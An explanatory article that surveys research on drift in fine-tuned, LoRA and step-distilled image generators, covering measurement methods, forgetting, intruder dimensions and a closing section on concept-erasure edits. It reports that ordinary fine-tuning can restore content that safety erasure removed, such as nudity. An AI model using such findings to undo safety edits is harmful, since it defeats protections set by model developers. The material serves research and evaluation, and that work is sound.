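# Do fine-tuned and distilled image generators inherit the properties of their base model?

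## What is a derivative image generator, and what counts as drift?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Training one from scratch takes an enormous collection of captioned images and a lot of computing power, so few organisations do it. Far more people start from a model whose weights, the numbers a network learns in training, are available to download. They adjust those weights, or train a second network to reproduce what the first one does, and publish the result under a new name. The model they started from is called the base model, or parent, and the new one is called a derivative.

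An image generator is a derivative of another model if it starts from that model's weights or learns from training signals the model provides. Sharing its internal layout is not enough. Playground v2 has the same layout as SDXL, a widely used base model from Stability AI, but its makers trained it from scratch. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the statistical traces that generators leave in their images and found that Playground v2 was as far from SDXL as from two older Stable Diffusion families.

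Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, counted about 56,240 text-to-image models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* (2026) puts the number at over 90,000. Neither count separates base models from derivatives, but other evidence suggests that a large share come from a few bases. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models of every type on the site. They found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had more models derived directly from it than any other. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a UK AI Security Institute study on screening for child abuse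 material, collected 63,288 small add-ons for image generators. Of those with an identifiable base, 68.7% belonged to the FLUX family and 18.5% to SDXL.

People also use these derivatives. In the commercial image service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), 22.3% of requests used at least one add-on, and customers used 874 different ones.

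Derivative models usually come with little documentation. Across all types of model, Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation page was roughly twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had pages with automatically generated text. Someone who picks a fine-tuned version of SDXL therefore often has little information about it beyond what others have learned about SDXL. Whether that knowledge applies to the fine-tuned version depends on how these models make images and on what each kind of further training changes.

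### From noise to image

Most open image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. The training program takes an image x and blends it with random noise ε:

zₜ = αₜx + σₜε

The subscript t marks how noisy the image is. As t rises, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows, until nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy version zₜ, t and the image's caption, and learns to remove the noise. In the version given in *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), the network predicts the clean image, and training minimises the average squared error of that prediction. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the other common form, in which the network predicts the noise. The two forms are equivalent because the clean image can be calculated from zₜ and the noise.

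To make a new picture, the software runs this in reverse. It starts with an image of pure noise, and a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the image, and the sampler (the routine that manages the process) uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image. These two steps repeat about 20 to 50 times until the image is finished. Most models do all this in a compressed "latent" space, as a course guide from the University of Virginia (2026) explains, and a separate decoder network then expands the result into pixels.

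A flow model, such as those in the FLUX family, follows the same routine, but its network predicts a different target, the direction from noise towards image. Training favours paths that are as straight as possible. The sampler moves the noisy image a short way in the predicted direction, then runs the network again. A straighter path needs fewer steps because a long step along it causes less error.

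The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. With the same weights, prompt, sampler and settings, the same seed gives the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Some samplers also add random noise at later steps, and the seed fixes that too.

One more setting matters for everything that follows. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022, makes the network predict twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then uses

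ε̂ = ε(zₜ, no prompt) + w × [ε(zₜ, prompt) − ε(zₜ, no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. At w = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At w = 5, it multiplies that difference by five, which gives pictures that fit the description better and usually look cleaner. However, different seeds then produce pictures that are more alike. The same weights can therefore behave quite differently at two guidance settings, so anyone comparing two models has to report the setting used for each.

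### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning means continuing a base model's training on new images, usually only a few. DreamBooth is the classic method. Ruiz and colleagues took three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and paired each with a prompt like "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string that has almost no meaning in the base model. About 1,000 training steps, which took around five minutes on a data-centre graphics card, were enough to link the string to that dog. The derivative could then generate images of the dog in a bucket or in front of the Acropolis.

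The original DreamBooth changes all of the network's layers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper: it freezes every weight matrix W of the parent and learns an addition to it,

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Take a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds 1,000,000 numbers. At rank 8, B measures 1,000 by 8 and A measures 8 by 1,000, so there are 8,000 + 8,000 = 16,000 numbers to train and store, or 1.6% of the original. That is why hobbyists can train LoRAs at home and trade them as small files. Many combine the two methods and train a DreamBooth subject as a LoRA.

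A small file can still change the whole layer. The product BA is a full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, so adding it can alter every entry of W. For an input v, the layer now computes Wv + B(Av). Because of the low rank, the extra term is always a combination of the same eight directions, but it appears whenever Av is not zero, which can happen for prompts that have nothing to do with the new dog.

Preference optimisation is further training that makes a generator more likely to produce images that people prefer, or that a model of their preferences scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data are pairs of images for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Training raises the probability of the chosen image and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the base model. Other methods first train a reward model to score images, then train the generator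 to produce images that score highly. SDXL and SDXL-DPO are a parent and child of this type. In *CSF*, Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026) tested a method for recognising a model's ancestry on 13 derivatives, including SDXL-DPO, a FLUX LoRA and a distilled version of SDXL.

Many preference recipes include a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and its parent. KL divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, and their order matters for how varied a distilled model's images are.

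Step distillation aims at speed. A student model learns to produce in one to eight steps what its teacher produces in dozens. Methods differ in what they ask of the student. LCM trains it to jump straight to the end of the teacher's sampling path, while DMD2 compares the student's images as a whole with the teacher's distribution. Turbo relies heavily on a second network that tries to tell the student's images from real ones. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 few-step models with the slower generators they replace. Half of the pairs, with the settings the team used, were these:

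| Slower model | Few-step model | Steps | Guidance | Image width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Turbo | 30 to 4 | 5 to 0 | 512 |
| SDXL | Lightning | 30 to 4 | 5 to its own recipe | 768 |
| SDXL | LCM | 30 to 4 | 5 to 1 | 768 |
| SDXL | DMD2 | 30 to 4 | 5 to 0 | 1024 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-schnell | 28 to 4 | 3.5 to 0 | 512 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SenseFlow-FLUX | 28 to 4 | 3.5 to 3.5 | 1024 |
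| FLUX.1-dev | SwD-FLUX | 28 to 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 1024 |

(A guidance of 0 here is the software's way of switching guidance off. Putting w = 0 into the formula above would make the sampler ignore the prompt.)

In every row, the weights and the number of steps both change, and in most rows the guidance does too. A user who swaps SDXL for Turbo sees the combined effect of these changes, but a researcher can't tell from the two sets of images which change caused a difference. Each pair also matches a model with its substitute, whose teacher may have been a different model.

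A model can go through several of these processes in turn. FLUX.1-dev has the most derivatives on Hugging Face, and Black Forest Labs distilled it from another model, FLUX.1 Pro, as KDnuggets notes. NitroFusion-Realism's teacher was DMD2, which came from SDXL, so Yin and colleagues attribute the drift between SDXL and NitroFusion to the whole chain rather than the last stage. People also merge models by averaging the weights of two parents, and FLUX.1-Turbo-Alpha packages a step distillation as a LoRA, which users can combine with LoRAs for style or subject. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of IBM language models with 147 members over five generations.

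They also compared licences, languages, task labels and other entries in the models' public descriptions. On these traits, models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. The comparison did not cover what the models produce, so it does not show whether their outputs inherit properties from the base model.

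### Comparing distributions

A generator can produce many different images for the prompt "a photo of a car", depending on the random starting noise. Its output distribution gives the probability of each possible image across all starting noises. Drift is a difference between the output distributions of a derivative and its parent for the same prompt, beyond what random sampling explains. Some drift is intended. For example, a DreamBooth derivative should draw the new dog when the prompt contains "[V] dog". If it also draws that dog more often than its parent does when the prompt contains just "a dog", that drift is unintended.

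Nobody can list the probability of every image a model might generate, so researchers sort a sample of its images into categories and count them. Lee and colleagues used prompts that leave a choice open, such as one for a dangerous urban nocturnal animal. They generated 30 images per prompt, each with a different seed, and had a classifier label the species. The counts give an estimate of how often the model produces each species for that prompt. The full test used 42 prompts, or 1,260 images per model, which they priced at about $50 on a commercial service.

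A single pair of images cannot show whether a derivative has drifted from its base model. Suppose that half of the cars the base model generates are red, but only 30% of the cars its derivative generates are. If we draw one car from each model, the chance that exactly one is red is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If we instead draw two cars from the base model with different seeds, the chance is also 0.5, so a mismatch is equally likely whether or not the distribution has changed.

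Giving both models the same seed isn't enough to show whether the derivative still produces the same mix of images. It removes one source of chance, and any difference between the two pictures shows that the weights have changed, since unchanged weights would return an identical picture. But a derivative could turn the car from seed 17 from red to grey and the car from seed 18 from grey to red, and still make half of its cars red. A handful of same-seed pairs may also look alike even though one colour in ten has disappeared from the derivative's output.

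Even when they are large, two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical tallies, so the measured gap between a base model and a perfect copy of it would still be above zero. Researchers can measure the gap due to noise with a control that compares the base model with itself under new seeds. Only a gap larger than that counts as drift.

Laria and colleagues ran this control on fine-tuned and edited models. They generated images from the base model and the changed model using 10,000 prompts from a public collection. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks images down into separately measurable visual concepts, to score how much more or less of each concept appeared, with 0.5 meaning no change. When they compared the base model with itself under different seeds, the scores clustered tightly around 0.5. For most of the changed models, the scores were more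 spread out, with a noticeable number of concepts near 0 or 1. The control was somewhat strict, because the changed models were compared with the base model using the same seeds.

Noise alone can make two identical models look different. Yin and colleagues measured gaps as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. When they simulated 64 labels per model across 11 colours, with no true difference between the models, the average gap was 0.197. A test that treated such raw gaps as real differences would have raised a false alarm 98% of the time. In their real data, SDXL and its LCM student differed by 0.204 in colour. The team estimated a noise floor by resampling SDXL's own labels and comparing the resamples with each other. Subtracting that floor left a gap of 0.054.

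Subtracting the floor works well for ranking models but is not a sound significance test, since it still gave false alarms 56% of the time in the same simulations. The test used for firm claims splits each sample in two. One half is used to find the direction in which each colour has moved, and the other to measure how far it has moved in that direction. Chance fluctuations in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel, and the false alarm rate fell to about 5%. Detection still depends heavily on the number of seeds. For a true gap of 0.15, this test detected the difference 31% of the time with 8 images per prompt, 75% with 32 and 92% with 64.

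Much of the literature on fine-tuning and distillation reports other metrics, very often FID and CLIP score. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the resulting features are on average. A lower FID means the sets are closer. CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to encode the image and the prompt, then calculates the similarity between the two codes. Ruiz and colleagues, for example, used CLIP score to show that DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion followed prompts better than a rival method, at 0.305 against 0.255.

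FID and CLIP score are both poor detectors of drift. FID usually compares generated images with real ones, as Hugging Face describes it, so a parent and child can score the same while differing from real photographs in different ways. Computing FID between parent and child avoids this problem, but the averaging can still hide a large change in one category. Laria and colleagues computed it this way for SPM, a method for erasing a chosen concept from a model, and got a low FID of 3.6. Yet when they built a classifier from each model's images, its accuracy on one everyday category fell by as much as 18.9 points. CLIP score is computed one image at a time, and a grey car fits "a photo of a car" as well as a red one does. In Yin and colleagues' data, changes in CLIP score accounted for about 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects.

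### Kept, weakened or strengthened

The properties of a distribution vary in degree, and further training can leave a property unchanged, weaken it or strengthen it. The words "inherit" and "lose" don't cover the case where a derivative has more of a property than its parent. The verdict also depends on which property one names. If a derivative draws nearly all of its cars in the colour its parent used most often, the same change has reduced variety and strengthened the default. Drift is measured relative to the parent, so it can be an improvement, and a move away from a biased parent may be welcome.

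In tests on pictures of occupations, one few-step model strengthened the gender stereotypes of the model it replaces, one weakened them and one apparently kept them. Yin and colleagues generated images for 32 occupation prompts with 64 seeds each and scored how much each few-step model amplified its parent's perceived gender bias, with zero for no change. Turbo strengthened the bias by 0.070 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.113), while an LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 weakened it slightly, by 0.026 (interval 0.003 to 0.048). The LCM version of SDXL scored 0.001, so it seems to have kept its parent's bias, but the interval of −0.030 to 0.036 also allows a small shift in either direction, including one as large as the weakening in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pair.

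## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned on a few images?

Someone who fine-tunes a generator on five photographs of a dog only wants it to be able to draw that dog. The fine-tuned model may also start to draw cars in different colours, or draw a particular flower less accurately. Nothing in the training procedure checks for these unintended changes.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is its average error on the training images. The base model was trained on an enormous collection of images that included cars, so an adjustment that made it worse at generating cars raised the loss, and later steps corrected it. When the model is fine-tuned on five photographs of one dog, the training images include no cars, so the loss doesn't rise if the model gets worse at generating them.

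The cars are at risk because the same weights serve every prompt. Take a layer that turns an input v into Wv. One step of ordinary gradient descent on one training example changes W by −ηgvᵀ, where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a different input u, the layer's output then changes by

−ηg(v · u)

The dot product v · u measures how much the two inputs overlap. If v · v is 1 and v · u is 0.3, u gets 30% of the shift that the step made for the dog. Only an input perpendicular to v gets none. Overlap is likely to be largest for prompts close to the training caption, such as plain "a dog", and people first noticed a problem with these prompts.

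### Language drift and its remedy

Ruiz and colleagues described two side effects when they introduced DreamBooth in 2022. They called the first language drift, after a problem in which language models trained on a narrow task gradually lose their general command of language. When they fine-tuned a generator on photographs of one dog, the word "dog" increasingly produced that dog, and the model slowly lost the ability to draw others. The second was a loss of variety. The subject tended to appear in the poses and from the angles of the training photographs, especially after long training.

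Their remedy was the prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning starts, the unchanged base model generates up to about 1,000 images for the prompt "a dog". Training then uses these alongside the photographs:

loss = error on the photographs ("a [V] dog") + λ × error on the base model's own images ("a dog")

The weight λ was 1. The second term rises if the model can no longer reproduce the dogs its base model generated, so training has to keep both.

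The team tested this on Imagen, a Google image generator, with 15 subjects. To measure language drift, they generated random members of the subject's class and scored their similarity to photographs of the subject. A high score means that other members of the class, such as other dogs, have begun to look like the subject. The score was 0.664 without the new term and 0.493 with it. The term also slightly increased variety among images of the subject, from 0.371 to 0.391, but reduced their likeness to the subject from 0.712 to 0.684. The comparison has no score for unmodified Imagen, so it shows that the term reduced drift but not how much remained.

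Ruiz and colleagues wrote that, with a careful set-up, large generators seemed to take in new information "without forgetting the prior", meaning what the model already knew. But their extra images all come from the subject's own class. When the subject is a dog, the second term of the training loss covers only other dogs, and neither term covers cars, flowers or street scenes.

### Drift in unrelated concepts

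In *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) studied "open-world forgetting", their name for damage that may turn up anywhere in what the base model could draw. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten subjects, including a lamp, a lighthouse, a cat and two people, with about five images of each. They used DreamBooth in its LoRA form and Custom Diffusion, a method that changes only some of the weights linking the prompt to the picture. Both included prior preservation, with 200 generated images per subject. No fixed test can cover everything the base model could draw, so they sampled it in several ways.

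Fine-tuning also changed the colours of generated images. For each of 19 prompts, such as a face, a cow, a forest and a street, the researchers generated 1,000 images from the base model and from every derivative. They plotted each pixel on a standard chart of visible colours to get a colour distribution for each set of images. Their Color Drift Index measures the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. Two sets from the base model with different seeds were 0.11 apart on average, while the DreamBooth derivatives were 0.56 from the base model and the Custom Diffusion ones 0.52. Drift varied by prompt. With DreamBooth, it was 0.35 for cars and 1.01 for pedestrians. When the researchers changed the background colour in the training photographs, the colours of unrelated generated images changed too.

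The team also computed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same kind of network features as FID but is not inflated by small samples. KID was 0.01 between two sets of images from the base model and 1.41 between DreamBooth and the base model. The contrast was much weaker with FID, which was 31.3 between two sets from the base model and 46.0 between DreamBooth and the base model.

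Colours can shift while a model still draws the right objects, so a further test checked whether the model had become worse at telling concepts apart. To use a diffusion model as a classifier, the researcher adds noise to a real photograph, has the network predict that noise once under each candidate caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly, averaged over the ten subjects. The "all weights" column comes from an extra comparison without LoRA, and the last column uses a correction explained below.

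| Test set | Photos per class | Base model | DreamBooth, all weights | DreamBooth, LoRA | LoRA with drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50 | 81.6 | 69.9 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| Pets | 14 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Food | 5 | 71.1 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
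| ObjectNet (household objects) | 5 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 27.7 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 21.4 |

Average accuracy fell on every test set after ordinary DreamBooth training. The worst drop for a single class exceeded 60 points (64 on Flowers). That figure calls for some caution because, with five photographs per class, each photograph is worth 20 points, and picking the worst of 102 classes makes a chance result more likely. On CIFAR-10, which has 50 photographs per class and only ten classes, the worst-hit class still lost 32.4 points.

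All these derivatives were trained with prior preservation, so the 2022 remedy still leaves a lot of drift, though it does help. With no generated images in the training mix, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.2% and colour drift was 0.87. Adding 50 images raised accuracy to 76.1% and reduced colour drift to 0.64. Adding more made little further difference, and even with 2,000 images the figures were 77.1% and 0.51, still well short of the base model.

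Laria and colleagues then made a small change to the formula. In prior preservation, the network sees a noisy version of one of the base model's dogs and has to predict the noise that was really there. Even the base model makes errors at this, so the term is above zero from the start, and training keeps pulling the weights towards a better fit to those particular 200 images. The new version, drift correction, takes the base model's own prediction as the target:

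λ × ‖ε_base(zₜ, "a dog") − ε_new(zₜ, "a dog")‖

This term is zero when the derivative's predictions match the base model's and grows as they diverge. It cut average colour drift from 0.56 to 0.30 and KID from 1.41 to 0.27. Likeness to the subject barely changed (0.424 before, 0.428 after), and fit to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.790 to 0.780. In a user study, 24 participants judged the corrected derivative's picture closer to the base model's 66% of the time.

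Matching the parent on pictures of dogs also helps preserve the model's pictures of aircraft. This may be because inputs overlap, so that training on one prompt affects the output for others, and constraining the weights on one prompt limits changes elsewhere too. The protection is incomplete, since the colour drift of 0.30 is nearly three times the difference between two sets of images from the base model.

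Most of these measurements come from a 2022 base model. The team also applied DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Sana, and compared images from the same prompt and seed before and after fine-tuning. The images changed by similar amounts in all the models. But storing Stable Diffusion's weights with less numerical precision, without any new training images, had roughly the same effect. The same-seed comparison therefore shows that newer models are affected, but not how far their output distributions drifted.

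### What an average can hide

In *DriftScope*, published in July 2026, Laria and colleagues took up the same problem with different tools, and added methods that erase a concept as well as methods that teach one. Their concept scores, which the previous section introduced, have this form:

ω(k) = σ(average strength of concept k in the derivative's images − average strength in the parent's images)

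The function σ maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. A concept with a score near 0 has become rarer or fainter across ordinary prompts, and one with a score near 1 has become more common or stronger. The score doesn't measure whether the derivative model can still draw the concept when someone asks for it.

A second classifier works from finished pictures, unlike the 2024 classifier. The model generates 240 images for each class, CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average of those lists becomes the class's prototype. The classifier then assigns each real test photograph to the class with the nearest prototype. If the derivative's tulips no longer look much like tulips, their prototype moves and real tulips end up in the wrong class. This method can miss a loss of variety, because the average of 240 images can stay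 the same while the images become more alike.

The results fell into three groups. EraseDiff, which the team tested as a way to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, wrecked the model. One CIFAR-10 class lost 91.9 points and one flower class lost 98.1. FID between parent and derivative was 321.6, so the standard metric caught the damage, but so would anyone who looked at a few pictures. (Whether erased content later comes back is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

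SPM, the erasure method that had a low FID despite a drop of 18.9 points in one class, is the more worrying case. Its KID was also low, at 0.00002, and an average over classes would not have helped much either. Suppose a test has 100 classes, and two fall by 40 points each while the other 98 are unchanged. The mean fall is only (2 × 40) / 100 = 0.8 points, even though the model is broken for a user who needs one of those two classes.

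DreamBooth produced the third pattern, with average changes near zero and a wide spread. On Flowers with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mean change was −2.88 points with a standard deviation of 12.21. The paper's results table defines that spread as variation between derivatives trained on different subjects, but its discussion treats it as evidence that a few flower classes suffered badly and most did not. By the table's definition, the damage depends heavily on the training subject, and at least one derivative must have fallen by roughly 15 points or gained roughly 9. The standard deviation would then not show how the damage was divided among the flower classes.

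Some of the spread may also come from the classifier. In the 2024 study, Flowers accuracy fell by a similar amount on average with LoRA and with training on all weights, but the standard deviation across the ten derivatives was 2.5 points for LoRA and 6.6 for training on all weights. *DriftScope* reports a control with different seeds for the concept scores but not for the classifier. Without one, we can't tell how much a prototype moves just because it comes from 240 new images.

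*DriftScope* claims more broadly that FID and KID stay flat until a model is nearly unusable. The 2024 results do not quite fit that, since KID rose sharply for derivatives that still worked. The difference probably comes from which images were compared. The 2024 study computed KID for one prompt at a time, on 1,000 images of forests or 1,000 images of streets. *DriftScope* reports a single value for each pair of models, which apparently pools many kinds of image, so a change in one kind has little effect on it. KID can therefore still be useful to someone who already suspects that a particular prompt is affected.

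### Searching for the words that moved

Every test so far needs someone to choose the classes or prompts in advance. The tool that gives *DriftScope* its name searches for the trouble spots. The user supplies both models and a template, such as "A photo of a" followed by a blank, and the software does the following:

1. A language model trained to fill in blanks proposes a word. A set of adjustable numbers placed before the template steers its choice.
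2. Both generators receive the completed prompt and the same starting noise, and run the first four denoising steps. These early steps settle most of what the picture will contain.
3. The software reads out the cross-attention maps of both models. These maps record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each region of the picture.
4. It measures how far the two sets of maps differ.
5. It works out which adjustment to the steering numbers would increase that difference, makes the adjustment and starts again.

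The quantity it tries to increase is

D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σₗ ‖A_parent − A_derivative‖₁

where p is the prompt, A is an attention map, s runs over S seeds, l runs over layers, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Step 5 needs a slope to follow, and a choice between whole words has none. During the search the software therefore works with a soft approximation to that choice. Neither generator's weights change. The team ran the search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often.

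For SPM with nudity as the target, the words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet". For DreamBooth trained on a dog, the words were "dog", "woman", "cat", "car" and "photo" with Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 3.5, they were "bible", which few people would think to check, "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil".

To check whether these words really marked the larger changes, the team generated 100 pictures per word from both models. They then searched for the words on which the two models agreed most and compared the two groups. The search worked well for SPM, an erasure method. Same-seed pictures from parent and derivative had an average CLIP similarity of 0.88 for the high-drift words and 0.96 for the low-drift ones. For DreamBooth, the gap was small on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.81 against 0.85), and the search has not yet been shown to work on 3.5, the newest base model tested. Similarity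 there was 0.81 for both groups, and after fine-tuning on a lighthouse, "girl", "man" and "face" appeared among both the most and the least changed words.

The score is also misleading when a derivative is damaged all over, as the team acknowledge, because the attention maps then differ everywhere. It covers the maps of the whole prompt, so a high rank for "bible" means that the two models process a sentence containing "bible" differently, though the bible itself may look much the same.

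According to the abstract, the tool needs no access to real data or "model internals". The claim about internals is misleading, because the software has to read attention maps inside both models and backpropagate through them, which takes a full copy of each. The method can therefore be used on a fine-tuned version of SDXL from Hugging Face, but not on a commercial generator that only returns images.

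### Does LoRA drift less than full fine-tuning?

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small low-rank addition, BA, so it matters whether this damages unrelated outputs less than training all the weights does. The formula gives only weak reason to expect less damage. At the start of training, B is zero and A is random. The first step on an input v changes the output for another input u in proportion to (Av) · (Au), while in full fine-tuning the change is proportional to v · u. A random A preserves such overlaps on average, so low rank does not by itself protect unrelated prompts, and experiments are needed to show whether LoRA does less damage.

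The table above has the most direct evidence from image generators. On all seven test sets, LoRA lost less than training all the weights did. On CIFAR-10, LoRA lost 5.7 points and full training lost 11.7. The team did not report how faithfully the fully trained versions drew their subjects, so part of LoRA's advantage could be that it learned less. The choice of loss function made about as much difference as the choice of method, since drift correction recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points LoRA lost. *DriftScope* can't add to the comparison because its method description says that DreamBooth tuned the full model, but a figure caption calls the same derivatives LoRAs.

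Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, compared LoRA, two related methods and full fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained on characters, toys, scenes and art styles without prior preservation, and saved 234 versions of the model. Among other things, they measured how well each version kept the base model's way of rendering a requested style. No method was consistently best: LoRA did best for scenes such as a canal and a waterfall, while full fine-tuning did best for one film character. Every prompt contained a trained concept, so the study did not test how fine-tuning affects images of untrained subjects, such as cars or flowers.

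In the team's tentative ranking for variety, whether LoRA did better than full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. Full fine-tuning came first at 0.000001 and last at 0.000005, with LoRA in the middle. The team also saw trained concepts leak into each other. Waterfalls and sculptures from other parts of the training set appeared in pictures of a castle, apparently triggered by the words "forest" or "peacock". This leakage was more pronounced in versions that had learned their concepts more closely.

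The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is larger in CLIP, the network that matches images with captions. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP on one image set and then tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of images of everyday objects that were not used in the fine-tuning. CLIP's original accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.3%. After training on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell to about 53% with LoRA (86.4% of the original) and about 25% with full fine-tuning (41.2% of the original). Both versions learned the new task well, with accuracies of 95.2% and 97.2%. LoRA also kept more of the original accuracy with three other training sets, but on one of them, a set of traffic signs, it learned the new task much less well (80.8% against 94.6%), so that comparison isn't fair.

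In the same study, Xia also tested a remedy for full fine-tuning that takes little compute, which was to average the fully trained weights equally with the original ones. The averaged model kept 90.8% of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy, up from 43.9% without averaging, and still reached 94.5% accuracy on the satellite images. Both results are about as good as LoRA's. But the study used CLIP to classify images, not generate them, so the effects can't be assumed to be the same size in a generator.

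### Intruder dimensions

The closest study of why models forget when fine-tuned with LoRA was done on language models. Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) built on this work. They found that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods have learned the new task equally well, and then looked for the cause in the weights.

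Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each part takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts were nearly the same as before. After LoRA, the team found strong new parts whose output directions resembled none of the original ones. They call these intruder dimensions. A part counts as an intruder if the cosine similarity between its output direction and every original output direction is below a chosen threshold.

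Versions with more intruders had lost more of their earlier ability. In a series of runs on RoBERTa, a small language model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97. In LLaMA2-7B it was a looser 0.59. To test for cause and effect, the team reached into finished models and turned down the strongest intruder in each matrix:

W_new = W + BA + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is the intruder, λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. In one RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 reversed 33.2% of the forgetting with no loss of accuracy on the new task. In one LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reversed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down an original part of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause the forgetting and that much of their strength is unnecessary for the new task.

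LoRA's advantage also disappeared at high learning rates, where it produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The team also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, adding each finished LoRA to the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated with each task, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

That last set-up resembles merging one LoRA after another into an image model and publishing the result. These studies don't test whether intruders accumulate in that case too, and none of them compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5. A user who keeps the LoRA as a separate file has a safeguard that full fine-tuning lacks, because the software can apply the LoRA at any strength λ, as W + λBA. At λ = 0 the model is exactly its parent again, so the simplest way to avoid the drift on prompts that don't involve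 the new dog is to switch the LoRA off.

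## Do safety edits and bias corrections survive later fine-tuning?

People train LoRAs to use them, so they can't always avoid drift by switching them off. That drift matters more when someone has edited the base model to stop it from drawing certain things, such as naked bodies or a living artist's style. A hobbyist may download the edited model and train it on photographs of a dog, with no interest in the erased content. In several experiments, this kind of training brought back some of that content, and nearly all of it for a few erasure methods.

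### What erasure does to the weights

Concept erasure edits a trained model instead of retraining it on data that excludes the unwanted pictures. Many methods focus on the cross-attention layers, which link the prompt to the picture.

ESD, a widely used method, fine-tunes the model against a frozen copy of itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use an objective of the same kind. To erase guns, they first compute a target from the original model's predictions, written ε₀:

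ε* = ε₀(zₜ, no prompt) − λ × [ε₀(zₜ, "gun") − ε₀(zₜ, no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the same as in the guidance formula, but it is subtracted instead of added, so this target pushes the picture away from guns. Training adjusts the weights until the model's prediction for "gun" matches ε*. The number λ sets how strong the push is.

UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without any training steps. With the new weights, the word for the unwanted concept has the same effect as a chosen replacement word, while the words on a separate list keep roughly their original effects. Gradient ascent is a cruder method that trains the model to get worse at predicting pictures of the concept.

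A model that draws no guns when asked may still be able to draw them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the model can still draw a gun but the word "gun" no longer makes it do so, from removal, where the model is unlikely to draw a gun whatever the prompt. In the paper's tests, the erasure methods ESD and UCE behaved mostly like avoidance and gradient ascent like removal, although some methods fit different categories in different tests. Removal also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52% of images after gradient ascent and 75% after UCE.

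### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

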